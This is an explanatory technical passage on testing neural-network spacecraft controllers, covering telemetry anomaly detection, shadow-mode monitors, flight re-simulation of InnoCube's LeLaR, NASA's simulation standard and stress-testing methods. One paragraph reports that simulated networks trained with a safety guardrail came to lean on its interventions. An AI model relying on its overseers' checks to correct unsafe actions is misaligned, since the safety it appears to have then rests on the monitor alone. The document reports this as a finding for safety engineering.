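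Ordinary changes in temperature can look like drift. Djebko and colleagues tested a ground model of InnoCube in a vacuum chamber and used data from about −4 to 16 °C, the range they expected in orbit. On the third axis, the gyroscope's slowly changing error had a standard deviation about nine times that of its second-to-second noise. A cumulative sum tuned to the noise alone would raise false alarms almost at once. Engineers can correct the prediction for temperature, but if they recalibrate often, for example by resetting the baseline every week, they may hide a fault that develops over months.

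### How false alarms add up

Even a rare error becomes common when software checks many channels all day. Suppose a satellite has 100 channels, and software checks each one every second against a limit of 3 standard deviations. Normally distributed noise exceeds that limit, in one direction or the other, in 0.27 percent of readings:

100 channels × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 million checks per day

8.64 million × 0.0027 ≈ 23,300 false alarms per day

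To get down to one false alarm a day, engineers would have to raise the limit to about 5.3 standard deviations, which would miss smaller faults. They could also keep the limit at 3 and require three readings in a row to exceed it. That would give about one false alarm every six days (0.0027³ × 8.64 million ≈ 0.17 per day) if the noise were independent between readings. Temperature effects and sticking sensors often disturb readings for more than three seconds, so the real rate would be higher.

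One false alarm a day may still be too many. One mission in the European Space Agency's (ESA) public data had 118 anomalies in 14 years, or about 8 a year. If a detector found all of them but also gave one false alarm a day, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct, and operators could easily start to ignore it.

### Monitors in shadow mode

Operators can safely count a monitor's false alarms by flying it in shadow mode, where it records how it would have responded but cannot act. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew monitors this way on the flight it announced on 28 July 2026, in which a neural network controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit. According to AFRL, the flight carried two kinds of protection, both in shadow mode. A watchdog detects when the network is approaching situations that nobody has verified, so that a backup can take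 over. Guardrails check the satellite's state and the network's outputs, and intervene near predefined safety boundaries.

The watchdog's task resembles that of the distance check, and the guardrails resemble fixed limits, but AFRL does not explain what either one calculates. Its announcement gives no performance figures, so readers can't tell how accurately the satellite pointed, how often either system would have intervened, or whether intervening would have been correct. The flight shows that such monitors can run alongside a neural network in orbit, but it has produced no public evidence that they work.

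AFRL's earlier work suggests that the number of guardrail interventions would be worth publishing. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated guardrail that enforces 14 constraints on matters such as motion, power and temperature. It modifies only unsafe commands. Some networks that trained with a guardrail came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the scoring penalised them for each intervention. In flight, a satellite controlled by a dependent network could stay safe for months largely because the guardrail kept modifying the network's unsafe commands.

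AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, plans to run the autonomy software itself, called Solo, in shadow mode on its DeepSpace-2 mission. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, quotes the company's announcement of 22 September. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* describes a 200 kg spacecraft for a flyby and imaging mission, with launch planned for the last quarter of 2026. The company intends to fly another mission in 2027 that receives no commands from the ground after it separates from the rocket. The shadow test could show where Solo and the ground team disagree, but not how Solo copes with its own mistakes.

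### Results on public benchmarks

Researchers compare anomaly detectors on recorded telemetry in which experts have marked the unusual events. The largest public collection is ESA's benchmark, which Kotowski and colleagues built with spacecraft operators. It contains about 1.55 billion data points from 176 channels on two missions, and the detectors monitor 105 of those channels. Of the 844 events that experts marked, 148 are anomalies and 690 are "rare nominal events", such as commanded manoeuvres and resets, which look unusual but are intended. A reset is normal if it follows a command and an anomaly if it doesn't, so a detector needs the command log to tell which it is.

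The main score combines precision, the share of reported events that are real, with recall, the share of real events that the detector finds:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

This formula gives precision more weight, because false alarms waste operators' time. The benchmark also lowers the precision of detectors that mark long stretches of normal data, as *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) explains. The best results in the original tests were:

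| Mission and channels | Best detector | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Windowed iForest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all channels | GlobalSTD5 | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

Telemanom predicts each channel with a neural network and examines the residuals. Windowed iForest looks for stretches of data that are easy to separate from the rest. GlobalSTD5 is essentially a fixed limit at 5 standard deviations, yet it performed better than the neural networks on the full set of channels from Mission 2.

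Scores fell sharply when detectors had to monitor every channel. The small and full sets contain different numbers of events, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But Telemanom also did much worse on the small set after training on all channels, and Kotowski and colleagues point out that each added channel increases the chance of a false detection. The scores in the table count rare nominal events as events to find, because none of the detectors could distinguish them from anomalies. On anomalies alone, Telemanom scored 0.968 for the six channels of Mission 1. On Mission 2, no detector accurately distinguished the 9 real anomalies from the many harmless events.

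These baselines date from 2024 and mostly use default settings, so they may understate what detectors can do in 2026. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) combines several detectors and reports top-tier results in ESA's public challenge on Mission 1. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that neural networks trained on labelled events performed better overall than two statistical methods, one of which, Elliptic Envelope, uses the Mahalanobis distance. The statistical methods had competitive precision and needed much less computing. They also need no labelled anomalies, which a new satellite with a new controller won't have. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the same data to test detectors for small computers, a step towards running them on board.

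A smaller benchmark uses telemetry from ESA's OPS-SAT satellite. *Syn2Logic* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, describes it as 2,123 short segments, each summarised by 18 statistics, with 1,594 for training and 529 for testing. About 21 percent are anomalous, far more than operators would see in practice, so precision is higher on the benchmark than it would be in operation. A detector that finds 90 percent of anomalies and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal segments would have a precision of 83 percent here. If only 1 percent of segments were anomalous, its precision would be 15 percent.

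ESA removed the names of channels and commands from its large benchmark to protect sensitive mission information. Detectors therefore can't use the physical relationships between channels, such as the one between wheel speed and rotation that exposed InnoCube's false jump. A team that knows its own satellite may do better than the published scores suggest. However, the experts marked anomalies in satellite telemetry rather than wrong decisions by an onboard network, so even a high score would be little evidence that a detector can find such decisions.

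## Repeating a flight in simulation

When a turn takes longer than expected, the network or the spacecraft may be at fault, or the expected time may have been wrong. Engineers can repeat the flight on the ground in two ways to find the cause. In a replay, a ground copy of the network receives the recorded inputs, which tests whether the network in orbit produced the same outputs as the copy. In a re-simulation, a simulated spacecraft starts from the recorded conditions and responds to the network's commands, which tests whether the simulator predicts the flight. If a reaction wheel sticks, the re-simulation will differ from the flight, but the replay will still match the recorded commands because the network responded normally to the readings it received.

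### Replay

For a controller such as LeLaR, a replay takes four steps:

1. Load the weights that the satellite was using, and confirm the match with a checksum.
2. Feed in the recorded inputs in order, scaled the way the flight software scales them.
3. Compare each output with the recorded one, before any torque limit changes it.
4. If they differ, find the earliest second at which they do.

Even the software version can be uncertain. Shortly before Mars Pathfinder entered the Martian atmosphere in 1997, an unexpected message made its engineers suspect that the spacecraft had started an old version of its software still on board. NASA (2013) recounts that the spacecraft did not send down its version number and that the engineers had no time to ask for it. They had barely ten minutes left to order a reboot.

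Small differences between the outputs are normal, because two processors can round the same calculation differently. For LeLaR, an output of 0.0075 corresponds to 0.015 millinewton-metres, the smallest torque in the team's model of the wheels, so a difference far below 0.0075 would hardly affect the satellite. It could still be worth investigating if it appears in the third significant digit, because rounding in 4-byte numbers usually shows up around the sixth or seventh. A difference in the third suggests that the two copies are running different weights.

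Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a problem with these comparisons on LIME, a small satellite. Their network ran in shadow mode and chose between drifting, charging the batteries and slowing the reaction wheels. At first the experiment produced more data than the satellite could send, so the team removed everything that did not directly concern the network's choices. They then could not reliably match those choices with the telemetry behind them. The team restored the network's inputs to the data after the operators raised the data limit.

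After launch, the team also found that some telemetry was reaching the network in the wrong columns. For example, wheel speeds appeared in columns meant for other values. Some units also differed between the telemetry and the simulator. A replay from the network's recorded inputs would have missed both errors, because the ground copy would have received the same incorrect inputs and given the same answers. To catch these errors, engineers have to start from the raw telemetry and convert it with separately written software.

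A matching replay can confirm that a satellite is running its network correctly, but the network may still make bad choices, as LIME's did. The team varied battery charge and wheel speed across a grid and coloured each point by the action the network selected. The choices looked random, even where the right action was obvious. After training in a harder simulation, the network mostly drifted whatever its inputs were. Engineers can also use the grid as a replay test by running it both in orbit and on the ground, provided the network always takes its highest-scoring action. If it picks actions at random according to their scores, two identical copies can disagree, so engineers should compare the scores instead.

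### Setting up a re-simulation

A re-simulation needs the flight's weights and limits, plus a starting state: the attitude, the rotation rate, the wheel speeds and the position in orbit, which determines the magnetic field. Djebko and colleagues took the attitude and rotation rate from telemetry but accepted that the magnetic field might differ, because the wheels are far stronger than magnetic disturbances. A rough calculation supports them. In a field of 50 microteslas, the part of InnoCube's magnetism that one magnetorquer can't cancel produces at most:

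(0.459 − 0.35) × 50 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ newton-metres

This is about 1 percent of the 0.6 millinewton-metres that each wheel could apply under its later limit.

Timing needs more care. LeLaR's simulator calculates the satellite's motion ten times a second, while the network gives one command a second. On a real spacecraft, sensors, software and motors all add delays. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025) trained networks for the small satellite ArgoMoon with random delays of 0.5 to 1 second in the control loop, and allowed rotation of up to 0.1 radians per second. At that rate, an attitude reading one second old is wrong by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), ten times the pointing error they accepted.

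The ArgoMoon networks then steered towards their targets in tens of tests on a ground model of the satellite's computer, while a separate processor simulated the satellite's motion. The team credits this success to the delays included in training. Engineers who re-simulate a flight need to measure the actual delay or try several values, because with no delays in the simulator they may blame the controller for errors caused by the spacecraft's slow response.

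Sensor noise can't be the same as in flight, because nobody knows the exact error in each reading. Engineers instead draw random errors with the right statistics and repeat the run. The Würzburg team built its noise model from its vacuum-chamber recordings, divided into 60-second segments. Each simulated reading is:

reading = true value + b + w

The constant error b changes only from one turn to the next, while w changes at every step. For the gyroscope on the third axis, their standard deviations are 0.098 and 0.011 degrees per second. A hundred runs with different errors would give a range of settling times to compare with the flight. Djebko and colleagues report a single simulated time for each turn, so readers can't see how much of the difference between simulation and flight might be due to noise.

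Engineers must also compare the same quantities from the flight and the simulation. A simulator provides the true attitude, but InnoCube only estimates its attitude from gyroscope readings. A constant gyroscope error of 0.098 degrees per second would put that estimate off by nearly 6 degrees after a minute. Engineers should therefore compare the satellite's estimate with the one its software produces in the simulator. They also need to match the sampling rate, as the Würzburg team did by reducing its simulated data to one sample every two seconds.

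### Correcting the simulator from telemetry

Calibration, as NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it, means adjusting a model's parameters so that it agrees better with a reference, such as flight data. InnoCube's team calibrated its values for the satellite's magnetism and gyroscope error using the equation of rotational motion:

I·ω̇ + ω × (I·ω) = μ × B

Here ω is the rotation rate about each of the three axes, and ω̇ is how fast it changes. I contains the moments of inertia, so I·ω̇ is the torque needed to speed up or slow down the rotation. The cross product, ×, gives a result at right angles to both inputs and is zero when they are parallel. The term ω × (I·ω) appears because the sensors turn with the satellite. It accounts for how a body rotating about two axes at once can shift rotation between them without outside torque. On the right, μ is the satellite's magnetism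 and B is the Earth's magnetic field, so μ × B is the magnetic torque.

The measured values never balance exactly, so the team chose the magnetism μ and gyroscope correction b that gave the smallest total squared residual:

minimise Σ ‖I·ω̇ + (ω + b) × (I·(ω + b)) − μ × B‖²

The sum runs over all the samples, and ω is now the raw gyroscope reading.

The gyroscope correction and the satellite's magnetism have to be fitted together because their effects can be similar in size. If the satellite rotates at 4 degrees per second about the third axis, leaving out the gyroscope's second-axis correction of 0.761 degrees per second changes the calculated torque by about 0.03 millinewton-metres. The satellite's magnetism along its worst axis could cause at most 0.023 millinewton-metres in a field of 50 microteslas. If the fit had left out the gyroscope correction, part of the gyroscope's error would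 have been mistaken for magnetism.

The equation also determines which telemetry is useful. A constant gyroscope error does not affect ω̇, so it shows up only while the satellite is rotating. Magnetism parallel to the field produces no torque, so the data must cover several field directions. The equation has no term for the reaction wheels, so it applies only when they are not exchanging momentum with the satellite.

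The team refined the moments of inertia separately, using the design drawings, telemetry and analysis, and ended within 2.5 percent of its original estimates. This fit could not have determined both the moments of inertia and the magnetism, because doubling both I and μ leaves the equation balanced. A torque of known strength removes this ambiguity, and the team's magnetorquer test provided one. The measured strengths differed from the expected one by up to about 11 percent, so the test supports the assumed inertia only to within that margin.

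### LeLaR in orbit and in simulation

Djebko and colleagues re-simulated two series of turns. They counted a turn as settled once the error on all three axes had stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

| Series | Settling time in orbit | Settling time in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025, seven turns | 44 to 96 s, mean 66 s | 14 to 38 s, mean 34 s |
| 15 December 2025, six turns | 52 to 124 s, mean 87 s | 26 to 96 s, mean 50 s |

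Once settled, the satellite stayed within 1 degree of its target both in orbit and in simulation until the next turn or the end of the recording. The simulator therefore predicted the final accuracy reasonably well, but its settling times were far too short, with the real turn taking longer in 12 of the 13 cases.

The average does not show how much the turn times varied in orbit. Six of the turns on 17 December and one on the 15th were the same 120-degree rotation from near rest. Each took 36 or 38 seconds in the simulator, but in orbit they took 44, 44, 52, 66, 74, 92 and 96 seconds. The simulator left out something that made the real satellite's behaviour vary. The wheels' poor response near zero speed is a more likely cause than their delay after power-on, since the wheels are turning slowly when the satellite starts from rest. The delay can't be the main cause because the wheels were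 already running when these turns began.

These results do not establish whether the simulator or the network is at fault. A turn takes longer if a wheel does not respond to commands for ten seconds, but also if the network overshoots the target and has to turn back. In a closed loop, each error also changes everything that follows, so the flight and simulation records soon differ widely.

Engineers can separate the causes by taking the network out of the loop. They can feed the recorded torque commands to the simulated wheels and check whether the wheels reach the measured speeds. Then they can feed the measured speeds to the simulated satellite and check its rotation against the telemetry. If the wheels don't match but the satellite does, the wheel model needs work. InnoCube's published telemetry omits every other command, so repeating its flight this way would be only approximate.

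### Using the conventional controller as a check

Re-simulating a different controller is another way to separate the causes. On 15 December, InnoCube also flew both series under its original proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a formula that sets a higher torque the further the satellite is from its target and a lower one the faster it is turning towards it. The PD controller settled within 1 degree in three of the seven turns in one series and two of the six in the other. It settled in every turn only after the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees for one series and 2 degrees for the other.

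Djebko and colleagues do not report re-simulating these turns. If the PD controller also settled about twice as fast in the simulator as in orbit, the simulator would be the likely cause, because two unrelated controllers would have shown the same mismatch. If the PD controller's simulated times matched the flight, the network would become the more likely cause. The simulator could still be at fault, though, because the network's more aggressive commands might cause wheel behaviour that the PD controller's commands do not.

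The PD controller is also simple enough to check by hand. For an error of 1 degree with the satellite at rest, its formula gives a torque of about 0.035 millinewton-metres on the first axis and 0.007 on the third, where the team scaled the torque down to suit the lower inertia. The smallest wheel torque in the simulator is 0.015 millinewton-metres. If the real wheels do not respond to smaller commands, the controller would stop correcting the third axis once its error fell below about 2.2 degrees, and the first axis below about 0.4 degrees.

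This fits the flights fairly well, because the largest errors were on the third axis and the necessary thresholds were close to 2 degrees. It doesn't explain one turn in which the error later reached 5.6 degrees. But it suggests that the PD controller missed the 1-degree target partly because of its settings, which the team had chosen for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees. So the flights are a poor comparison of the network with conventional control, though they are still useful for testing the simulator.

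### Whether to retune the simulator

The Würzburg team left the wheel faults out of its simulator to test how the network handled unexpected faults. It saw no reason to add them later except to find the best performance the network could achieve.

The decision was reasonable for that experiment, but monitoring needs a more accurate simulator. The simulator predicted 38 seconds for the 120-degree turn, while normal turns in flight took up to 96 seconds, so the alarm threshold would have to be at least 58 seconds above the prediction. A new fault that added 30 seconds to a 44-second turn would not trigger the alarm.

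Giving the simulated wheels the delays from the flight itself would be better than giving them random delays, which would help only a little because the predictions would then vary as widely as the flights. If telemetry shows that the first wheel did not respond to commands for eight seconds, engineers can make the simulated wheel do the same and see whether the turn now takes as long as the real one. Any remaining difference needs another explanation.

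A team can make almost any simulator match a flight by adding enough faults. The usual safeguard against this is to tune the simulator on some flights and test it on others. With LeLaR's public telemetry, someone could fit a wheel model to the turns of 15 December and try to predict those of 17 December. The original simulator would still be useful for testing how a network handles unexpected conditions.

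### Astrobee's simulations, ground tests and flight

Astrobee's developers compared their network's behaviour in more settings before and after it reached orbit. Astrobee, a cube about 30 cm wide, uses electric fans to move through the space station. Its network commands three forces and three torques. Stewart and colleagues counted a movement as successful if the robot ended within 0.1 metres and 20 degrees of its goal.

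| Setting | What the team tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 10,000 simulated robots, with ten sets of random goals | 92 percent succeeded, or 89 percent with large changes in mass |
| NASA's Astrobee simulator | The network inside the robot's own control software | Reached the 0.5-metre undocking target, less smoothly than the standard controller |
| Granite table on the ground | A real robot floating on air, able to move only in a plane | Undocked with and without an extra arm |
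| Space station | A real robot moving freely | Stopped short of 0.5 metres, but within tolerance |

Each setting could reveal different problems. NASA's simulator could expose faults in how the network connected to the rest of the software, while the table allowed tests with real fans but only half of the robot's possible movements. The sequence was sensible. The flight result was close enough to complete the undocking.

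The flight was an undemanding test of the simulator, though. The 0.1-metre tolerance is a fifth of the distance, and the published comparison between simulation and orbit covers only the undocking. The robot also rotated, moved to another position and docked again, but a network that succeeds 92 percent of the time would complete four movements in a row about 72 percent of the time, so the flight can't confirm the success rate.

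The team also had a network that succeeded in only about 10 percent of simulated cases because its training did not gradually increase in difficulty. It never ran on a real robot, so nobody knows whether it would have failed as often there. Stewart and colleagues believe that their other simulation results would also have held on the station if there had been time to test them. That is plausible for the successful networks, but a single flown network is weak evidence for it.

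### Mars Pathfinder's resets

Mars Pathfinder is a well-documented precedent for reproducing a flight fault on the ground, although it involved conventional software. After the spacecraft landed in 1997, its computer repeatedly reset, and each reset cancelled the rest of that day's activities. *What really happened on Mars?* is a first-hand account by Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team.

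The computer divided its time between tasks of different priority. A high-priority task had to distribute data from the instruments eight times a second. Sometimes it needed a software lock held by the low-priority weather task, but medium-priority tasks kept interrupting the weather task, so it could not release the lock. Programmers call this priority inversion. Another task then detected that the distribution was unfinished and reset the computer.

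The engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in their laboratory. The software contained a tool that recorded each switch between tasks. It produced too much data to send from Mars, but the engineers could use it freely on the ground. They reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the cause obvious. A second-hand account, *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*, calls the laboratory system an exact replica of the spacecraft, but Reeves does not claim an exact match.

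The team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it and gave priority to the landing software. Tests before launch had missed it because they assumed lower data rates than the spacecraft achieved on Mars. The repair changed one setting that affected every lock of that type, so the team checked for side effects by analysis and testing before sending the change.

Replaying a neural network's inputs would not reveal a fault in which the network calculates every output correctly but delivers it late because another task is using the processor. Finding such a fault requires a ground copy that includes the flight computer and its other software, and it may require many runs. If the fault appears in one run out of 50, there is about an 82 percent chance that it will not appear in ten runs.

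### NASA's standard for simulations

A simulation that matches a few flights may still be unsuitable for deciding what a spacecraft should do next. NASA's standard for models that support decisions, NASA-STD-7009B, has 43 requirements. Each programme decides whether to apply it, though NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions. The standard specifies what engineers must do and record, but they choose the methods.

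Verifying a simulator means checking that its software correctly implements the design, while validating it means checking how accurately it represents the real system for its intended use. The domain of validation is the range of inputs for which the simulator's results compare well with reference data. Those data may come from the real system, a similar one or a more detailed simulation.

The Würzburg team did not have to follow NASA's standard, but its simulator makes a useful example of what the records could contain:

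| Required record | Possible entry for LeLaR's simulator |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Training a network to turn InnoCube |
| Assumptions | The wheels respond to every command above a minimum torque |
| Known defects | No power-on delay and no false jumps in measured wheel speed |
| Domain of validation | Pointing accuracy after turns that began at up to about 3.5 degrees per second |
| Permissible uses | Estimating pointing accuracy, but not how long a turn will take |

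A simulator with a known defect can still be used, but the people who rely on its results must know about the defect. The standard also requires criteria for deciding when a model is obsolete, because changes to the real system can invalidate it. On InnoCube, the tighter limits after launch were such a change.

Engineers must also record how critical the simulation is, based on how much it influences a decision and what could happen if the decision is wrong. InnoCube can idle safely, so the team might lose an experiment if a prediction is poor. The same simulator would need much stronger evidence behind it if engineers relied mainly on it when approving a new network to dock one spacecraft with another.

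NASA asks for separate assessments of the simulator and of each set of results. The simulator assessment covers the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical reviews and management of the development process. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the scale runs from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A 4 for validation requires all outputs to compare well with data from the real system. LeLaR's simulator could not receive a 4 while its settling times were wrong, however well it predicted pointing accuracy. NASA has since added guidance on AI models to its handbook for applying the standard, according to the change log in NASA (2026).

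The standard distinguishes a simulator's domain of validation from its limits, beyond which it no longer works correctly. Outside that domain but within those limits, the simulator can produce plausible results that no reference data support. For example, LeLaR's simulator could calculate a turn that starts at 15 degrees per second, but all 13 re-simulated flights began at less than 5 degrees per second.

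## Simulating combinations that were never tested

Telemetry helps engineers decide which untested turns to simulate, because it records the conditions that the satellite really meets. Figures from different parts of the LeLaR paper by Djebko and colleagues allow this comparison for the network that flew most of the turns:

| Condition | Last round of training | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rotation rate | −5 to +5 degrees per second on each axis | Up to 6.16 on the third axis |
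| Delay before the wheels respond after power-on | None | Up to about 20 seconds |
| False jumps in measured wheel speed | None | More than 150 rpm |
| Wheel speed at the start of a turn | 0 rpm | Probably around 100 rpm for some turns |
| Share of the satellite's magnetism left uncancelled | Up to 25 percent on each axis | About 24 percent on the worst axis |
| Length of a turn | 100 seconds | Up to 132 seconds to settle |

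The fast start of 13 December 2025, from which the network settled in 58 seconds, may not be unusual. The paper gives six starting rotation rates, and two exceed 5 degrees per second. One is from the 13 December start, and the other, 5.57, is from a turn InnoCube flew under its conventional controller. Both were on the third axis, where the satellite has the least resistance to turning. Six values are a small sample, but they suggest the training range was too narrow for ordinary operation.

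The magnetism was only just within the training range, and the 24 percent figure assumes a magnetorquer of the expected strength. If the magnetorquer on that axis is as weak as the weakest one the team measured, the figure is 32 percent, and the satellite has been flying outside the training range. This matters little while the wheels, which are much stronger, do the steering.

A combination can also be new even if each value in it appeared in training. In an earlier round of training, practice turns began with the wheels at 500 rpm in either direction and the satellite at rest. In the last round, they began with the wheels at rest and the satellite rotating. No practice turn began with both in motion, although such states did occur partway through turns. In orbit, a turn could begin that way if a new command arrived before the previous turn had finished. On 17 December, the commands came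 120 seconds apart and the slowest turn took 96 seconds. The turn of 8 December took 132 seconds, so on the same schedule the next turn would have started before it finished.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues name these departures in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. An outlier lies outside the specified range of a listed condition, as the fast start did. A novelty lies within every listed range but would fall outside if the list included one more condition. InnoCube's wheel delay fits this description. Engineers can deal with an outlier by widening a range, but for a novelty they have to add the missing condition to the simulator. They cannot detect a novelty by checking against the existing list.

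The two departures can also interact. If the third wheel does not respond for 20 seconds while the satellite rotates at 6.16 degrees per second about that wheel's axis, the satellite turns by 123 degrees before the network can slow it down. On 13 December the third wheel responded first, so the axis with the fastest rotation was the first to come under control. A useful next simulation would make the third wheel respond last, because this case did not occur in training or in any reported flight above 5 degrees per second.

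### Counting the combinations

Suppose the team wants to vary the starting rotation rate, the wheel delay, the moment of inertia and the uncancelled magnetism, each on three axes. That makes 12 conditions. With a low, a middle and a high level for each, the number of combinations is:

3¹² = 531,441

Adding the starting wheel speeds and gyroscope errors on three axes, the size of the turn and the delay in the control loop brings the list to 20 conditions:

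3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401, or about 3.5 billion

If each run covers 100 seconds of flight, a simulator that works 200 times faster than real time would finish the first set in about three days and the second in about 55 years. The real flight processor normally has to run in real time, so with it in the loop, even the first set would take 615 days.

Large simulation campaigns take computing time, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive space systems, warns that they soon produce more output than engineers can review by hand. The grid is also coarse. It tests starting rates of only −5, 0 and +5 degrees per second, so it would miss a failure that occurs only near 3, and 6.16 is outside its range.

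Engineers can measure how much of a conventional program's code their tests have exercised. NASA's optical navigation software for the Orion spacecraft has 8,800 lines and went through 21,322 test cases, according to *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues). The unit tests covered every combination of conditions in the code's decisions. This measure is almost uninformative for a neural network such as LeLaR, which performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single command exercises nearly all of its code. NIST, the US standards institute, considers it difficult or even impossible to test neural networks by such measures. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) therefore bases assurance on how much of the input space the tests cover.

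### Covering every pair

Pairwise testing requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one run. Three conditions with two levels each have eight combinations, but four runs cover all the pairs:

| Run | Starting rotation | Third wheel | Magnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Prompt | Weak |
| 2 | Slow | Delayed | Strong |
| 3 | Fast | Prompt | Strong |
| 4 | Fast | Delayed | Weak |

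Run 4 combines fast rotation with a delayed wheel, run 3 combines fast rotation with strong magnetism, and every other pair of conditions also appears in at least one run. The runs will therefore reveal any failure that two conditions cause together, whatever the third one is. They will miss a failure that needs fast rotation, a delayed wheel and strong magnetism at once.

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twelve conditions form 66 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 594 combinations to cover. Fifteen well-chosen runs can cover them all, and 15 are also enough for 20 conditions. Fifteen random runs would miss about 100 of the 594.

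Three-way testing does the same for every set of three conditions. The 12 conditions have 5,940 three-way combinations of values, and standard algorithms cover them in fewer than 100 runs. A 15-run pairwise set can cover at most 3,300 of them. For a small simulator like LeLaR's, there is little reason to stop at pairs, since 100 runs take less than a minute at 200 times real time. With real hardware in the loop, a team may only be able to do 15 runs.

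Both methods work best when a few conditions cause the failure and the levels chosen for those conditions include the ones that trigger it. Neither gives the failure rate in orbit, because the runs deliberately include rare combinations far more often than the satellite would meet them.

A coverage table remains useful after launch. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes combinatorial methods for describing a model's operating envelope and recognising when the model is leaving it. A ground team could sort each turn's telemetry into the same levels and check whether any earlier run contained that combination. The table would flag a fast start with a delayed third wheel, even if both had appeared separately, but only if someone had already added wheel delay to the list.

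### Random and weighted sampling

In random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws the value of each condition from a probability distribution. If the distribution matches real operation, the share of failed runs estimates the real failure rate. Random runs also test values between the levels of a grid, so they can find the failure near 3 degrees per second that a three-level grid would miss.

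Like random samples of images, random runs often miss rare cases, including combinations of extremes. Only one run in 1,000 will have three particular conditions all in the top tenth of their ranges.

The distribution of starting conditions matters as much as the number of simulated runs. LeLaR's training spread the starting rates evenly, which was a sensible way to teach the network to handle them all. But most turns in orbit began close to rest because they followed another turn. A failure rate from evenly spread runs would reflect the conditions in training rather than in flight, so engineers need telemetry to estimate how often each condition occurs in orbit.

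Importance sampling simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Every run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in flight ÷ probability of the conditions in the simulation

estimated failure rate = total weight of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

Suppose a very long wheel delay occurs in one real turn in 1,000, and engineers include it in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each run with the delay has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of those runs fail and all the others succeed, the estimate is:

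100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 turns

An ordinary random sample of the same size would have an 82 percent chance of finding no failure at all.

The estimate is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are. If the long delay actually occurs in one turn in 100, the estimated rate is ten times too low. The method also handles unexpected failures badly. A run without the delay has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among those runs would raise the estimate from 0.0002 to about 0.0022. Engineers therefore need to know roughly which conditions are dangerous before they start, and after launch much of this knowledge comes from anomalies in telemetry.

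### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to look for failures. At each step of a simulated flight, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a wheel that fails to respond to a command. It uses the results to choose better disturbances in later attempts. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the method looks for the most likely failure, not just any failure. An early application tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system by searching for the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision. The search requires no knowledge of the tested system's inner workings, so it suits neural networks.

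A typical scoring rule for the search is:

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + bonus for a failure − penalty for ending far from one

The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. Suppose the search finds two ways to make a satellite spin too fast. One needs three disturbances, each with a chance of one in ten, for a combined chance of one in 1,000. The other needs a single disturbance with a chance of one in 200. The second is five times as likely, so it gets the higher score and engineers see it first.

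This makes adaptive stress testing a good choice after an anomaly, when a team wants to know how a mild fault could become a serious one. It could start from the recorded state of 13 December and vary only the time at which each wheel begins to respond. However, the method does not measure how often failures occur. A search that finds no failure may have stopped too soon or covered the wrong cases, and it can use only the disturbances engineers specified.

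In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) assess whole regions of conditions at once. Their method aims to bound what a network can do anywhere in a region, including under conditions that fall between individual simulation runs. The result would still depend on the model of the spacecraft.

### Stress tests before a CubeSat flight

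Hobbs and colleagues applied combinatorial and adaptive stress testing to a network that later flew on a small satellite. The network chose where the satellite should point, and conventional software turned it. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When these requirements conflicted, avoiding the Sun took priority.

The team ran thousands of tests, including the stress tests, on a simple model of the satellite. It then ran ten tests with the flight processor and eight with attitude-control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in calculating the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The earlier runs on the simple model had not led the team to correct either problem. Hobbs and colleagues do not report how many failures the stress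 tests found, so readers can't tell how much those tests added to ordinary simulation.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor on target until about 1,250 seconds into the test, then turned it away as the Sun approached. The team re-simulated the test after the flight, and the simulated attitude mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the real one. The largest differences came while the satellite settled after big turns, which is also where LeLaR's simulator was least accurate.

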